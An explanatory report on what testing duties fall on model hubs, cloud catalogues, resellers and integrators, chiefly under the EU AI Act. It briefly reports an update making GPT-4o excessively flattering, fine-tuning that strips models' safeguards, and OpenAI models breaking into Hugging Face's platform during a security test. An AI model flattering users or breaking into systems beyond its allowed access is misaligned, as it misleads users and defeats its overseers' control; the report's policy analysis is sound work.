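# Safety testing duties of platforms that host and redistribute third-party AI models

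## Who stands between a model's developer and its users

A model hosting platform is a business that stores AI models it did not train and lets others download or run them. Examples include Hugging Face, Civitai, Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock. Many companies get their models from such a platform, or from a software vendor that relies on one, and never deal with the developer. A platform's safety testing duties are what law, contract or its own policies require it to find out about a model before and after passing it on. These duties are hard to determine because a model may change hands several times before it reaches a user, and may change form each time.

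A model consists mainly of weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training produces and that turn an input into an output. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to them, and open-weight if anyone can download, run and alter the weights. Both kinds have intermediaries between developer and user, but open-weight models usually have more. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that repeated modification and redistribution, often across borders, make it harder to establish who is accountable for harm.

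### One model's route from developer to user

A model's behavior in use depends on its settings and filters as well as its weights. Settings include the system prompt (instructions given to the model before the user's message) and the degree of randomness in its answers. Filters are separate programs that check inputs and outputs and block harmful ones. People rely on logs, the stored records of what users typed and how the model replied, to notice faults.

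The Chinese company Alibaba released the language model Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. It gained popularity on Hugging Face faster than any earlier model, with more than 13,000 likes in its first month, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Before the release, Alibaba controlled the model's weights, settings, filters and logs. Now it controls them only for the copies it runs itself. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. When outside evaluators found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, because nobody can recall the copies.

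Hugging Face is an open hub, a site where anyone can upload models for others to download. It stores a model's weights together with a model card, in which the uploader describes the model's training, tests and limits. The hub can delete its own copy of a model, but it cannot control the settings of a downloaded copy and receives no record of the prompts. If the developer supplied filters with the weights, the downloader can leave them out.

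Suppose next that a small group downloads the model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on medical questions, and quantises the result, storing the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The group uploads this version under a new name. It now controls weights that Alibaba has never examined. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring survey that independent developers' share of downloads had risen from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that individuals and small collectives who quantise, adapt and redistribute models now steer much of what typical users can run. Their changes can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which both benign and hostile fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been fairly safe. They also count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically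 to disable safeguards.

A cloud catalogue is a list of models that a cloud company selects and lets customers run on its servers. Microsoft lists more than 1,900 models in Foundry, among them hundreds from the Hugging Face hub in a collection that Hugging Face itself maintains. Customers can deploy a model there in two ways, depending on the model:

- With managed compute, the customer puts the weights on a virtual machine that it rents from Microsoft. If it wants filters, it has to connect them itself.
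- With a serverless deployment, Microsoft runs the model and the customer sends it requests. Language models come with default filters for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The customer can switch these off, and they do not apply at all if the customer reaches the model through an interface other than Microsoft's standard one.

An inference reseller also runs models on its own machines and sells access by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. It chooses which copy of the weights to load, the precision to run it at, the serving software and the default settings. Some customers buy through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of several resellers. Open-weight models make up a large part of this trade. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten models with the most tokens on the router OpenRouter in August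 2026 were open-weight, and that seven of those eight were built in China.

The integrator is the company that builds the model into its own product, such as an app that advises patients on their symptoms. It writes the system prompt, connects the model to documents or tools, adds filters if it chooses, and keeps the product's logs. If it buys access by the token from a reseller, it does not hold the weights and may not know exactly which ones the reseller has loaded. The patient using the app controls only what he or she types. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that users can often see little of what happens upstream. A user who downloads the weights and runs them at home, however, controls everything.

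### Kinds of host, by what they control

| Kind of host | Weights | Settings | Filters | Logs of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hub, download only | Hub holds one copy; downloaders can alter theirs | Downloader | Downloader, if anyone | None at the hub |
| Cloud catalogue, model on a machine the customer rents | Cloud company supplies them; customer runs them | Customer | Customer | Customer |
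| Cloud catalogue, model run by the cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company and customer | Cloud company by default; customer may switch them off | Cloud company and customer |
| Inference reseller | Reseller | Reseller and customer | Reseller, customer or nobody | Reseller and customer |
| Router | Holds none; chooses among resellers | Passes on the customer's choices | Router, reseller, customer or nobody | Router may keep its own |

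The most important distinction is between hosts that only distribute model files and hosts that offer hosted inference, which means running the model on their own machines and returning its answers. A host that only distributes files cannot filter outputs, because they appear on someone else's computer. It also cannot detect misuse, trace it to an account or cut that account off. A host that runs the model can do all of this, and some keep the necessary records. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of such controls, reports that Google's Vertex AI keeps prompt logs for 90 days when a classifier flags suspicious activity, and that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of all API use for 30 days by default. When the model on such a service comes from another company, the host keeps the logs, so Alibaba would learn of misuse of Qwen on a reseller's servers only if the reseller chose to report it.

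Some companies both distribute model files and run models for customers. Hugging Face does both, and Microsoft, which runs models, also lets customers download the files of some open models from its catalogue. What a host can reasonably do about safety therefore depends more on the service than on the company providing it.

### Four activities that all go by the name of testing

A host that says it tests the models it lists may mean any of four things, and success in one is little evidence about the others.

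File scanning checks for malicious code, including known malware, and for passwords that the uploader left in by mistake. Some formats for storing weights, such as Python's pickle, can carry instructions that run as soon as someone loads the model. Hubs are well placed to scan because they hold every file and can automate the check, but most do little of it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) compared model-sharing platforms and found that only Hugging Face ran comprehensive automated scans, repeating them each time an uploader changed a repository. A model that passes may still explain how to make a nerve agent, because the scan checks whether the file is safe for the computer that loads it, not what the model writes.

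An evaluation of dangerous capabilities measures the most harm that a model could help someone do, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a network. For an open-weight model, the evaluator has to assume that an attacker will train away the model's refusals, so a serious test starts by removing them. This is expensive and needs specialists. The developer is best placed to do it, with outside evaluators, because it knows what went into the training and is the only party that can still decide against release. Quantising a model is unlikely to add knowledge, so the developer's result should remain a fair guide to many later copies. Fine-tuning on new technical data can add capabilities, in which case the fine-tuner has to test again.

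Tests for harmful behaviour examine what the model does in use, such as whether it complies with a dangerous request, encourages a suicidal user, or agrees with a delusion. The results depend on the weights, the system prompt and the filters together, so they can differ between two services that offer the same model. The developer can test its own release and a fine-tuner can test the new weights, but only the company that runs the model, whether a cloud provider or a reseller, can test what it serves by default.

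The last activity is testing the finished product, such as checking whether the symptom app tells a person with chest pain to call an ambulance. The integrator is responsible for this, since nobody upstream knows who the app's users are or what the app does with the model's answers.

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) is the most detailed published division of safety testing work, and it gives hosts almost none of it. The guidance, which the non-profit coalition later expanded to cover open models, names a primary and a secondary actor for most safeguards. For safety and misuse evaluations, the primary actor is the "model provider", meaning the developer (the term has its own legal meaning under the EU AI Act). The secondary actors are those who adapt the model and those who build applications. Hosts appear under content moderation, where one suggested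 task is to check the documentation for evidence that a model has undergone appropriate testing, but they are not asked to run tests themselves. Partnership on AI adds that reviewing documents before upload might turn a host into a publisher and is poorly suited to software that changes constantly.

This division is sensible for a download hub but harder to defend for a reseller, which may be the only party that knows what it is serving. Partnership on AI puts both under the same heading. The division also assumes that the documents contain the necessary information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper from South Korean researchers, disputes this and proposes a "safety card" that would record the models a given model descends from, its safety training and its safety evaluation results.

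### The scale of the task

Hugging Face now holds more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's account of the platform's autumn report. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which announced the deal between the two companies, put its users at more than 18 million, including over 200,000 companies. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) that the number of model repositories (folders that each hold a model's files) rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or by about 2,500 a day. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on the site, counting datasets and applications as well as models.

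No host could run a behavioural evaluation by hand on 2,500 models a day, but a small share of models accounts for most downloads. About 85.6% of the models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the repositories, or roughly 44,000, account for 99.2% of downloads. In Hugging Face's spring survey, the 200 most downloaded models made up 49.6%, so a hub that tested only those would cover about half of its downloads. Download counts are a rough measure because automated systems inflate them, and a model built for a harmful purpose can do damage with very few downloads. Testing Foundry's 1,900 models would be a much smaller job, although Microsoft writes that the partner and community models, which make up most of the catalogue, are "typically validated by providers themselves".

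Even counting the models derived from one model family is difficult. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, in a summer report quoted by Constellation Research. By the autumn report, the total had passed 170,000. Alibaba's figure, which Fortune (2026) published in August, was over 300,000. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a derivative. In the spring, Hugging Face found about 113,000 by one method and more than 200,000 when it included every model whose uploader had tagged it "Qwen".

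The Chinese share of downloads varies just as much with the method. Hugging Face put it at 41% over the year before its spring survey. The Decoder reported 17.1% for August 2024 to August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. The periods differ, and about half of all-time downloads are of models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear country, so the result depends heavily on how each count treats those models. China ranks first in both counts, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) likewise dates China's lead in cumulative downloads to August 2025. A European or American customer is therefore often using a model whose developer, the party best placed to have tested it for dangerous capabilities, is abroad and has no contract with anyone the customer knows.

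### A test of one version and a service built on another

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, divide any safety claim about a model into two. The first is that someone evaluated a particular configuration and found that it had some property, such as refusing a class of harmful requests. The second is that people who use the model's name now reach that same configuration. They write r(i; c) for the configuration that a name i leads to in a context c, which includes things like the date, the region and the customer's account. The name is stable over a set of contexts C only if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. If it is not, they call the claim unbound. The claim may still be true of the system the evaluator tested, but nobody can tell later which system that was.

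The service behind a model's name can change without anyone acting in bad faith. Companies routinely update filters, prompts and serving software and keep the name. A third-party host may serve a quantised, modified or substituted model and still present it as equivalent to the original. Ristea and Mavroudis examined the most precise identifier that any company then offered, a "system fingerprint" that OpenAI attaches to its responses. In 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, no name had a fingerprint stable enough to rely on, not even the names that OpenAI had pinned to a date.

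Anyone who has the files of an open-weight model can confirm that two copies are identical by comparing their hashes, short codes that change if a single character of a file changes. A hash does not cover the system prompt or the filters, though, and customers who buy by the token cannot compute one because they never see the files.

In the case of the symptom app, Alibaba may have tested the original weights thoroughly. The fine-tuners check their version for medical accuracy and link to Alibaba's model card for the rest. A reseller finds the fine-tuned model on the hub, sees the link, quantises the weights again and offers the result under the same name. The integrator reads the card, assumes the model is safe and tests whether the app books appointments correctly. Hopkins and colleagues describe such cases with an older term, the problem of "many hands", in which responsibility is spread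 so widely that blame is easy to shift or lose. Each company can point to some test, but nobody has checked how the version the patient uses responds to a dangerous question.

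## When a host counts as a model's provider under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the European Union's main law on who must test an AI model. Its duties for models fall only on the model's provider. Under these rules, a host that is not the provider does not have to test a model, document it or check that anyone else has done so. Hosts are not the providers of most of the models they list, but in some situations they are, and in others their status is uncertain.

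### Models, systems and distributors

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is a component that becomes part of an AI system when someone adds further parts such as a user interface, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ on the Act. A set of weights on Hugging Face is therefore a model, and the symptom app is a system. A web page where visitors can chat with a model is probably a system too, because it has an interface.

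The Act's model rules apply only to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under a simpler indicator in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers) and can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. Models below the threshold still qualify if they can perform a wide range of tasks.

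Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 27 billion parameters, like Qwen3.8-27B, therefore passes the threshold after about 600 billion tokens, a small amount by current standards. Many of the smaller and narrower models on a hub fall outside the rules.

Article 3 defines a provider as a person or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, and making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A host that lists a model usually makes it available, but it is the provider only if it also developed the model, or had it developed, and placed it on the EU market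 under its own name or trademark.

EU product law usually gives duties to importers and distributors as well as to manufacturers. The AI Act does this for systems but not for models. *Article 3*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a distributor as someone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes "an AI system" available in the EU. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the same wording. The definition of importer also covers only systems. The omission of models seems deliberate, because the definitions of placing on the market and making available, which follow almost directly, include both systems and models.

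Under the Act, a company that passes on someone else's model is neither its distributor nor its importer. The Act has a term for what such a company does but does not name the company's role. A hub that stores only weights has no distributor duties under the Act. If it also offers finished applications in the EU, it may be a distributor of those, but a distributor's duties mainly concern high-risk systems, such as some used in employment or medical devices. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, has postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for safety components in products that other EU laws already regulate.

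### How the Commission applies the definitions

The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025. It alone enforces the Act's rules on models, and it has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Paragraphs 49 to 59 deal with providers. In the one-sentence example that matters most for hubs, a company develops a model and uploads it to an online repository that another company hosts, and the developer is the provider. A company that commissions a model and places it on the market is also the provider. When a consortium releases a model, the provider is usually its coordinator. The Commission adds that each case needs its own assessment.

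The guidelines also list ways in which a model can reach the EU market:

- a first upload to a public hub or catalogue for download
- access through an API (an interface that lets other software send the model requests) or a cloud service
- a software library, a physical copy, or a copy on the customer's own machines
- a chatbot on a website or a mobile app that contains the model
- internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU.

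A cloud company that is first to offer a model in Europe is its provider only if it also developed the model or had it developed. This list covers only when a model reaches the market, which is half of the definition of a provider.

The rules apply to providers anywhere in the world. If a developer supplies its model to an integrator in the EU, the developer is the model's provider, and the integrator may be the provider of the system it builds. If the developer supplies the model outside the EU and the integrator then sells its system in the EU, the developer normally remains the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, the integrator becomes the model's provider.

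The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines in 2026. Its accompanying web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentions no new version. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but describes the same 10^23 FLOP threshold. The July date is probably a mistake for 18 July 2025.

### What a provider must do

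Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, subject to the open-source exemption. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- give integrators the information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
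- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before it places the model on the market.

Article 53 requires the provider to record the tests it ran and their results, but does not require any particular safety evaluation. A provider that tested little for dangerous behaviour may therefore have little to record. A host cannot infer from a complete set of documents that anyone has checked whether the model will, for example, help someone make a weapon.

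Article 55 requires providers to evaluate only models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable and potentially dangerous models. The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate others. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. A host cannot tell from a model's size alone whether Article 55 applies, because training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, a 27-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold after about 62 trillion tokens.

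Providers of these models have four further duties, which the European Commission sets out in plain terms:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks.
- They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The AI Office counts cyberattacks and theft of the weights among these.
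- They must protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and misuse.

Safeguards do not take a provider out of the category. The Commission considers that a model with filters still poses the underlying risk, and it counts the filters only as part of the provider's work to reduce that risk. This makes particular sense for open-weight models, since people who download them can leave the filters out.

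The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts delivered to the Commission in July 2025, gives more detail on evaluating systemic-risk models in its Safety and Security chapter. Companies that sign it agree to use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art, to make a serious effort to draw out what the model can do, and normally to have independent outside evaluators test it. They also submit a safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that signatories must decide who in the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each systemic risk, and give those people enough staff, money and computing power.

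A provider that does not sign the Code must show by other means that it complies, and can expect more questions from the AI Office and more requests for access to its models. The Code contains no measures for a host that is not a provider. Outside evaluation is still immature. The European Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent, and the AI Office has since held a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators should be.

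### The open-source exemption

Providers of some open models do not have to keep documentation for the AI Office, give information to those who integrate the model into their own systems, or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the content used for training. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so it never removes the duty to evaluate a model.

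To qualify, a model must meet three conditions. Its licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The provider must not require payment in exchange. The weights, the architecture and information on use must be public, and that information must cover at least the model's capabilities, limitations and the kinds of input and output it handles.

Many licences loosely called open fail the first condition. A ban on commercial use disqualifies a model, as does a clause that requires companies with more than a certain number of users to buy a separate licence. A licence may include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights. A developer may also verify the identity of people downloading the model for security reasons, but the Commission treats collecting personal data for any other purpose as equivalent to charging for the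 model.

A developer can lose the exemption because of how it hosts its model. The Commission counts it as monetisation if a model is available only on the provider's own platform and users must pay for access, or if access is free but the platform shows paid advertisements. If Alibaba releases a model under a suitable licence on Hugging Face and also sells access through its own API, the exemption should still apply, because the paid service is optional. If Alibaba withdrew the free download and kept only the API, it would lose the exemption and have to provide documentation again. An independent reseller's prices should make no difference while the weights remain free elsewhere, although the guidelines contain no example of this.

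After NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face, a model that NVIDIA published only on that hub might no longer qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions if the hub began to show advertising.

A cloud company that lists an exempt model can read the model's public description, but the law does not entitle the company or its customers to any evaluation results. In the case of the symptom app, if the exemption covers the original Qwen model, Alibaba owes the integrator no documents beyond what it has published.

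### Five cases

The table gives the likely provider in five common situations. Under the Act's model rules, the provider must run a safety evaluation if the model has systemic risk, and otherwise nobody has to.

| Situation | Likely provider | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| An open hub stores a model that its developer uploaded | Developer | High |
| A cloud company sells access to another firm's model under that firm's name | Developer | Fairly high |
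| A platform offers a model under its own brand | Platform, if it had the model developed; otherwise disputed | High if commissioned, low if relabelled |
| A reseller runs a model whose developer has no EU representative | Developer | Fairly high |
| A developer's licence bars the model from the EU | Integrator that builds it into a product for the EU; no clear provider if a host only lists it | High for the integrator, low for the host |

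The guidelines directly address open hubs. A hub is the provider of any model that it trains and publishes itself. It is less clear whether every uploaded model has a provider. A hobbyist who shares a model outside any commercial activity may not be placing it on the market in the legal sense. A group that fine-tunes someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it used more than a third of the original training compute, which is rare.

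When a cloud company sells another firm's model, the developer meets the definition of a provider and the cloud company does not, although no example in the guidelines matches this case exactly. If the developer licensed the model to the cloud company for sale in Europe, that supply already placed the model on the market. The developer's duty to evaluate covers its own model, and Articles 53 to 55 do not require the cloud company to repeat the tests with the filters and settings its customers use. If the cloud company adds a chat interface, it may become the provider of an AI system, which carries separate duties.

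**A platform's own brand.** Under the guidelines, a platform that commissions a model and releases it under its own name is clearly the provider. It is less clear whether a platform becomes the provider by only renaming an existing open-weight model. On a literal reading it does not, because it neither developed the model nor had it developed. Under Article 25, a company that puts its name on someone else's high-risk system becomes the provider of that system, but the article has no equivalent rule for models.

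The opposite argument is that EU product law generally treats a company that sells goods under its own name as their manufacturer, and that customers who see only the platform's brand have no one else to ask. The literal reading of the current text is stronger. However, a platform that hides a model's origin should be ready to show who evaluated it, since the AI Office is likely to contact that platform first.

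A developer that has not appointed an EU representative may not be in breach, because the open-source exemption covers this duty. If the exemption does not apply, the breach is the developer's. The reseller does not take over the developer's duties by doing business in Europe. For physical goods, an importer would often fill this gap, but the Act has no importer role for models. The duty to test is therefore fairly clear in law but may be hard to enforce if the developer is abroad and does not respond. A reseller that wants assurance has to obtain it by contract or run the tests itself.

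Under the guidelines, an integrator becomes a model's provider if it sells a product containing the model in the EU even though the model's licence bars use there. The integrator probably cannot use the open-source exemption, because a licence that excludes EU users does not make the model freely accessible to everyone. It would then have to publish a summary of training data it may never have seen and, if the model has systemic risk, carry out evaluations that normally need a frontier laboratory's staff and budget.

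The guidelines do not cover a hub or reseller that only offers Europeans a model whose developer has excluded the EU. Because the host did not develop the model, on a literal reading nobody may be the provider until someone builds a product with it. It is also unclear whether a licence term excludes the EU clearly enough if the developer itself uploads the weights to a hub where Europeans can download them. If it does not, the developer remains the provider. A host can avoid the question by blocking downloads and requests from the EU.

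### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a host may still be listing older models that lack the required documents.

The Commission can now request information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A new implementing regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires the Commission to specify how a provider must give it access for an evaluation, and covers the use of independent experts. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36, which makes wide checks of hosted models unlikely.

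All these powers apply to providers. If an open-weight model proved dangerous, the Commission could require its developer to recall it, but Chapter V of the Act, which sets out the rules for models, contains no equivalent requirement for a hub that merely holds a copy.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said these questions covered protection of models from theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. Only some developers of the most advanced models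 received them, as the Commission was already in close contact with others. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that does not answer can expect a second request and then a fine.

No host is publicly known to have received a request in its role as a host. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the Commission had not named any recipients. Some large cloud companies also develop models, so if one of them received a request, the questions may have concerned its own models. Hugging Face came up in the debate about enforcement that summer because OpenAI's models had broken into its platform during a security test in July.

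Under Article 89, a downstream provider (a company that provides an AI system containing a model) can send the AI Office a reasoned complaint that the model's provider has broken the Act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for these complaints, which can concern documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. The public can also use a general complaint tool, and whistleblowers can use a confidential one.

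The company behind the symptom app could use the downstream channel if a model's developer withheld documents the developer owed. The company could not use that channel against the reseller for serving an untested version, unless the reseller was itself the model's provider. A host that only passes models on is not a downstream provider either, so it has to use the public tool if it cannot get documents from a developer.

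## When changing a model makes the platform responsible for it

Hosts often change a model before they pass it on. A reseller may quantise it to cut costs, and a cloud company may fine-tune it for a customer. According to the recitals of the AI Act, fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when the company that made the change becomes the new model's provider. Under paragraphs 60 to 71 of the European Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider only if the change is significant. The main sign of significance is how much computation the change took, and few hosts use enough to come near the threshold.

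### The one-third test

The rule applies to downstream modifiers, which are companies that change another provider's general-purpose model and are not acting on that provider's behalf. If Alibaba quantises or fine-tunes its own model after release, the Commission still counts the result as the same model, and Alibaba only has to update its existing documents. The same is true if a cloud company does the work on Alibaba's behalf.

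A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), its capabilities or its systemic risk. The Commission does not define "significant", but its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission expects a change of this size to alter the model enough that regulators and integrators need new documentation, and to use enough new data to raise copyright questions. If the original model had systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of such a change when assessing the model's risks.

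The threshold is a ratio because training on a given amount of text takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. A fixed FLOP threshold would cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones.

### A worked example

The usual estimate of training compute, six operations per parameter per token, is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The table applies this to a model with 70 billion parameters whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens.

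| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 100% |
| A fine-tuning job | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.007% |
| One-third line | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Line if the original compute is unknown | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 | 0.5% |

Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so it cancels out of the ratio. A modifier therefore crosses the threshold if it trains the model on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. The fine-tuning job in the table would have to be 5,000 times larger to reach that threshold.

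The last row applies only when a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. For most general-purpose models, the threshold is then a third of the 10^23 FLOP above which a model normally counts as general-purpose. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

The threshold is lower when a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model used, because the Commission substitutes roughly the smallest amount that a model in that category would have used. Otherwise a modifier could escape the rule by not asking. The fallback also penalizes modifiers who did ask, since a developer that keeps its token count secret can leave them with a threshold 63 times lower, as in the example. But it should seldom apply to well-documented models. A model card that gives the numbers of parameters and training tokens is enough for an estimate,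 and the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error.

The group that fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B for the symptom app is below the threshold on either basis. If it trained on 100 million tokens of medical questions, it used about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/2,000 of even the fallback threshold.

However, several small changes could add up. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, advises companies to keep a running record of their modifications in case these together produce a new model. The guidelines do not cover a chain of companies that each use less than a third of the original model's compute. If one group fine-tunes a model with 20% of its original compute and a second group does the same to the result, it is unclear whether either group has become the provider.

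### Duties after crossing the line

If the original model has no systemic risk and the change creates none, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. It must document the change and any tests it ran. Its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. The duty to appoint an EU representative and the open-source exemption apply as they do to any other provider.

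The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes the modified model has it too, so the modifier must meet all the requirements of Article 55, including safety evaluation. The guidelines do not limit these duties to the modification, which makes sense because testing whether a model can help build a weapon requires testing the whole model.

The modifier must also notify the Commission, giving an estimate of the compute and explaining how it arrived at the figure. The two-week deadline starts when the modifier knows that it will exceed the threshold, which may be before training begins. The modifier can argue that the modified model no longer matches the most advanced ones, for example because fine-tuning has narrowed its capabilities, but it bears the burden of proof.

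A modification can also push a model over the 10^25 threshold for the first time. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning compute probably counts towards the threshold, since the Act's recitals mention fine-tuning. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, reports that a draft of the guidelines would have made the modifier a provider in this situation. Hacker and Holweg welcomed the rule as a way to stop companies from dividing development between them to stay under the threshold.

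The final guidelines do not contain this rule, which leaves a narrow gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is above the 10^25 threshold, but the developer never trained a model above it. The second company is not the provider on the indicative test either, because it added less than a third of the original compute. The gap exists only for original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

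California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a running total instead of a ratio. It adds the compute from a developer's later fine-tuning to that of the original training run and compares the sum with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110, the US federal order that first used that threshold, did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

### Changes that use little or no training

Ordinary quantisation involves no training, so a reseller that only quantises a model has a modification compute of about zero. It would become the provider only if the Commission found a significant change on other grounds, which is unlikely because quantisation tends to make a model less capable. Quantisation can still change the model's behaviour, and the company that serves the quantised version needs to test for such changes whatever its legal role.

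Some users merge two or more models by combining their weights, often by averaging them, which takes very little computation. Under the guidelines, the compute that went into all the combined weights counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The guidelines do not explain whether the same applies to the one-third test.

If only the compute used for averaging counts, a merger never crosses the one-third threshold. If the compute used to train the added model also counts, merging two models that took equal compute to train is a modification of 100%. Most merged models on hubs combine fine-tuned versions of the same original model. It would be reasonable to count their shared training only once, and these mergers would then normally stay far below a third too, but the guidelines don't address this either.

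In distillation, a company trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the company builds the student from scratch, it is the student's developer, and the one-third test does not apply. If it starts with an existing model, it compares the compute it used with the compute originally used to train that model. It does not count the compute used to train the teacher in either case.

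A company can therefore transfer much of a powerful model's ability to a small one while the small model's compute stays low. Hacker and Holweg would address this by presuming that a student model has its teacher's capabilities unless evidence shows otherwise. The guidelines do count some of the compute used to produce the training data. A company that generates 100 private examples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100 toward the 10^25 threshold.

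The compute test does not apply to a host that only adds a system prompt, a filter or a set of documents for the model to consult, because the host has not trained anything. Hacker and Holweg would normally treat these additions as insubstantial changes, with exceptions for prompts that tell a model to produce hate speech or deceive people, and for document collections that could contribute to a catastrophe.

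### Fine-tuning services and control of the weights

Many platforms fine-tune models for customers who never hold the weights. The customer sends training data through an API, the platform runs the training, and the customer then sends requests to the new version. It may be unclear which of them modified the model. In footnote 12 of the guidelines, the Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. The likely results are:

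- If the model's developer runs the service and keeps the new weights, the change is probably the developer's own and the model remains the same model in law.
- If a host fine-tunes another company's model and the customer can download the result, the customer is probably the modifier.
- If a host fine-tunes another company's model and keeps the weights, either the host or the customer could be the modifier.

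In the last case, the footnote supports treating the host as the modifier. But the customer chose the data and the purpose, and arguably commissioned the model. If the customer sells the result under its own brand, it seems more reasonable to treat the customer as the modifier. For most fine-tuning jobs, who counts as the modifier doesn't affect AI Act duties, because the job uses far less than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines don't require a host to add up the compute used in separate customers' jobs.

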